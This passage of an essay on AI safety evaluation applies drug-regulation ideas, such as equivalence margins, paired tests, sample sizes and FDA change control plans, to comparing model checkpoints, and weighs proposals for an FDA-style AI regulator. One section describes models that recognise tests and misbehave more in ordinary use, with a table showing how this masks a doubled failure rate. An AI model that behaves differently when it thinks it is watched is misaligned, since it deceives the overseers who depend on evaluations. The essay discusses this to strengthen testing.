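The release version has 25 new failures and has repaired 10 old ones. The 90 prompts that defeat both versions say nothing about the difference between them, and neither do the 4,875 that both handle well. The upper bound becomes

(25 − 10)/5,000 + 1.645 × √[25 + 10 − (25 − 10)²/5,000] / 5,000 ≈ 0.30% + 0.19% = 0.49%,

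which is just inside the margin.

Matching the prompts reverses both results. The release version is now significantly worse than the checkpoint (*p* ≈ 0.02), but the increase is small enough to pass the comparability test. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of English and Korean puzzles, similarly reports significant differences between the two languages for four models in paired tests, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, within the 10-point margin.

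I would not want to defend so narrow a pass, and neither should the developer.

The formula is an approximation. A more careful formula, which calculates the uncertainty as if the true increase were exactly at the limit being tested, puts the upper bound at about 0.51 points, so the release version fails. The developer therefore has to specify both its formula and its margin in advance, and with a result this close, it would do better to plan a larger test.

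### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose the two versions are equally safe and each fails 2% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 0.5 points, separate samples would need

(1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005² ≈ 9,700

prompts for each version. The 1.645 keeps the risk of wrongly passing a version at the margin to 5%, and the 0.842 gives the 80% chance.

With matched prompts, the share of prompts whose outcome changes between versions replaces the term 2 × 0.02 × 0.98. In the worked example that share was 0.7%, so about 1,700 prompts would be enough. This reduction depends on the two versions failing on mostly the same prompts. If their failures were unrelated, about 3.9% of outcomes would change and matching would not reduce the number of prompts needed. Even with 5,000 matched prompts, a version that is truly 0.3 percentage points worse would have only about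 an even chance of passing.

*A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting* (2024) proposes equivalence trials for comparing a language model with human experts and states that such trials typically need smaller samples than trials that look for a difference. That is true only if the equivalence margin is wide. Halving the margin quadruples the sample, so a margin of 0.25 points would require about 39,000 separate prompts for each version.

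Matching also requires records that link results for the same prompt. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of when reasoning models should hand work to tools, kept the result for each of 5,000 problems but did not link the results across conditions. It could not run a paired test, so it calls its equivalence claim suggestive. An outside tester examining a checkpoint should therefore save every prompt and result, and developers should publish all four counts in the table above instead of two failure rates.

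### Severe harms and repeated sampling

A margin of half a percentage point may be acceptable for rude replies. Over 100 million conversations, though, it would allow 500,000 extra failures, which is far too many if each one gives instructions for making a pathogen. If the developer could accept only one extra failure of that kind in 10 million conversations, it would need 30 million trials without a failure, by the rule of three.

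Developers can instead measure something that happens before the harm and more often. For a biological weapon, this might be how many steps of a dangerous protocol the helpful-only model gets right, or how many hours a skilled attacker needs to bypass the safeguards. The developer can set a margin for either measure and keep the test to a practical size, but someone still has to judge how the measure relates to the harm.

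The developer should also read the 25 new failures. If 24 are mild insults and one is a usable recipe for a nerve agent, the release should stop, whatever the upper bound and even if ten earlier insults were fixed.

Sampling several answers to each prompt makes the comparison more precise, up to a point. In the worked example, the difference between the versions varies from prompt to prompt with a variance of about 0.007. Suppose 0.002 of this reflects lasting differences between the versions and 0.005 comes from random word choice. Ten answers per prompt would cut the random part to 0.0005 and, with the same average increase, lower the upper bound from 0.49 to

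0.3% + 1.645 × √(0.0025 / 5,000) ≈ 0.42%.

No number of repeats would bring it below 0.40, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts.

Repeats also matter because attackers can try many times. If an attack's chance of success per attempt rises from 0.1% to 0.15%, an increase of only 0.05 percentage points, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts rises from 63% to 78%. A margin for a safeguard should therefore apply to the attacker's chance of success after a realistic number of attempts.

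### Deciding and monitoring

If the upper bound is above the margin but the estimated increase is below it, as in the worked example with separate samples, the test may be too small, and more prompts could give a clear result. If the whole interval is above the margin, the release version is worse, and the developer has to fix it or make a new safety case. A model that has become much better at dangerous tasks might still be safe to release with strong safeguards, but the old claim that it lacked the ability no longer applies.

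The developer should not keep drawing new samples until one passes. A version whose true increase equals the margin has a 5% chance of passing each time and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten independent tries. A public record of every attempt would discourage such retesting.

If the release version must pass on every attribute, the chance of approving one that is worse on any of them stays at 5% or less. But good models will often fail. With 20 independent attributes and a 95% chance of passing each, an unchanged model would pass them all only 36% of the time. Developers need larger samples to avoid this, and they will be tempted to loosen the margins instead.

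After launch, the developer can apply the same graders to real conversations, as OpenAI does to check its Deployment Simulation forecasts. Outside evaluators can use Gao and colleagues' method to compare the public model's answers with saved ones. To catch gradual drift, the developer should compare each later update with the last fully tested version.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Some of the reasons for letting drug companies skip tests do not apply to AI. A manufacturer can never make two identical batches of an antibody, but a developer can copy a model's weights exactly, keep the old version indefinitely, and give both versions the same prompts on the same day. Rerunning a benchmark puts no patient at risk and usually takes hours or days, not years. Comparability should therefore excuse much less testing in AI than in medicine. A developer has no good excuse for reusing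 old results from an automated test it could have rerun, and only slow studies with people deserve the kind of allowance Q5E gives clinical trials.

In other respects, AI developers have a weaker case than drug companies. Q5E works because companies often know how a property of a drug affects patients. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI*, give the example of liver damage, which researchers have measured for decades and can model with established probability methods. They doubt that anyone can yet assign probabilities to many of the harms that advanced AI might cause, some of which nobody may have imagined. No one knows how many extra injuries follow from a half-point rise in harmful answers. Q5E calls for further studies in such cases, so many AI comparisons would end without a clear pass.

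Unlike patients taking a tablet, some users of an AI model also try to make it cause harm. These attackers search for the one prompt that gets past a safeguard, so comparing average failure rates suits ordinary use much better than deliberate misuse.

A drug also cannot recognise that it is in a trial. Carpenter and Ezell warn that training may lead advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in use. This can defeat even a perfectly run comparison. Suppose both versions misbehave 0.1% of the time when they recognise a test, but they differ otherwise:

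| | Tested checkpoint | Release version |
|---|---|---|
| Tests recognised | 20% | 60% |
| Misbehaviour when no test is recognised | 2% | 4% |
| Misbehaviour measured in testing | 1.62% | 1.66% |

The checkpoint and the release version misbehave at almost the same rate in tests, but in ordinary use the release version misbehaves twice as often as the checkpoint. The developer should treat test recognition as an attribute with its own margin, though this helps only if the developer can measure recognition reliably.

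### Predetermined change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already uses a version of this idea for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer normally has to make a new submission to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a December 2022 law, it can instead describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan and ask the agency to approve them along with the device.

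According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan has three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** what the manufacturer intends to change, and how the device should perform afterwards.
- **Modification protocol:** how it will manage data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed in advance, and deliver the update.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

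Suppose a company sells software that flags suspicious moles in photographs. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on new images and add support for another camera, provided the software still catches at least 95% of melanomas in a test set. The FDA says test images should never have been used in training and should generally come from different clinics. Under the plan, the company could release an update that catches 96% without asking the FDA again, but not one that catches 93%.

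The FDA recommends that a plan cover a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and all of them must keep the device within its intended use. The manufacturer of the mole software could not use its plan to turn the software into a general tool for diagnosing skin conditions. A change to the plan itself generally needs a new submission. If a manufacturer departs from the plan, its device may be legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can then seek to seize it or stop its sale. Manufacturers should state on the label that the device has a plan and that updates may change its performance.

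The rules also guard against gradual drift. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. If that existing device has a change plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version the FDA cleared, without any changes made under the plan. The changed version becomes a valid reference only after the FDA clears it in a later submission.

The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), keeps the same three parts. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that it includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission. A separate draft, FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), covers devices more generally. RAPS reports that Jessica Paulsen, an FDA official, said in 2025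 that some companies were proposing change control plans for changes that needed no submission.

A plan of this kind could work for routine changes to a chatbot, such as a new numerical format or an updated classifier. The developer would state the tests and margins in advance, and outsiders could check whether it kept to them. Such a plan would work badly for a new round of reinforcement learning, because nobody can list beforehand everything the model might learn. A general chatbot also lacks the narrow intended use that makes a device plan manageable. Without a regulator to approve and enforce it, the plan would be a voluntary commitment.

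### Arguments for and against an FDA for AI

Shibu (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, favours an approval system for AI like the FDA's. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out such a system and recommends building the necessary expertise and institutions before applying it to the most advanced models.

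The best argument for approval is about incentives. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) points out that a drug company cannot sell its product until a regulator approves it, whereas rich technology firms can treat fines as a routine expense. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* unintentionally illustrates the weakness of fines. Clark Stanley paid a $20 fine after federal chemists found in 1916 that his snake oil was mostly mineral oil.

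Carpenter and Ezell explain that a regulator's veto, besides keeping bad products out, leads companies to run more tests and follow the regulator's methods more closely, because they will need its approval again for their next product. A developer that is free to launch has little reason to run a comparability test that might delay the release, but it would have a strong reason if it could not launch without one.

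Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, adds that most of the people and computers capable of testing advanced models belong to the companies that sell them, and she contrasts this with drug trials. Drug companies also run their own trials, so the contrast is weaker than it looks, but they must follow rules they didn't write and give the results to a regulator.

Opponents worry most about delay and political abuse. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding back an advanced model could do more harm than holding back a drug, because the model might speed up work across the economy. It also argues that large companies can afford lawyers and survive long waits, while start-ups and universities can't. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects an approval agency to come under the industry's influence and to punish companies the government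 dislikes.

Delay is a real objection to slow reviews, but a weak one to rerunning automated tests on the release version, which adds days. The risk of abuse of power is harder to answer, and events in 2026 made it more than theoretical. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) describes how an executive order in June set up government access to new models for up to 30 days before release, with no public criteria. She also describes how an export-control order shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days. *What Should Be Done* says that nobody, including the government, knew what a company had to do to get permission. The Cato Institute concedes that formal approval would at least offer due process and some predictability, which the informal system lacks. Cato's evidence is therefore stronger against secret rules than against approval itself.

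Carpenter and Ezell object more fundamentally that approval requires a clearly defined product. A drug regulator can combine reports from thousands of patients because they all took essentially the same molecule. But developers and their customers can alter an AI model through fine-tuning or new software, and a regulator must then decide whether the result is a new product and whether old reports still apply. Carpenter and Ezell treat this as a problem to solve, not as proof that approval cannot work. They also show that approval does not guarantee later testing. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to study them further.

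TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded standards body in July 2026, similar to the one that oversees American stockbrokers. The article also reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one for aviation, with power to block unsafe models. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first share models voluntarily up to 30 days before release. If developers kept training during that time, the body would be testing a near-final checkpoint, and it would need a comparability rule before it could apply its findings to the released model.
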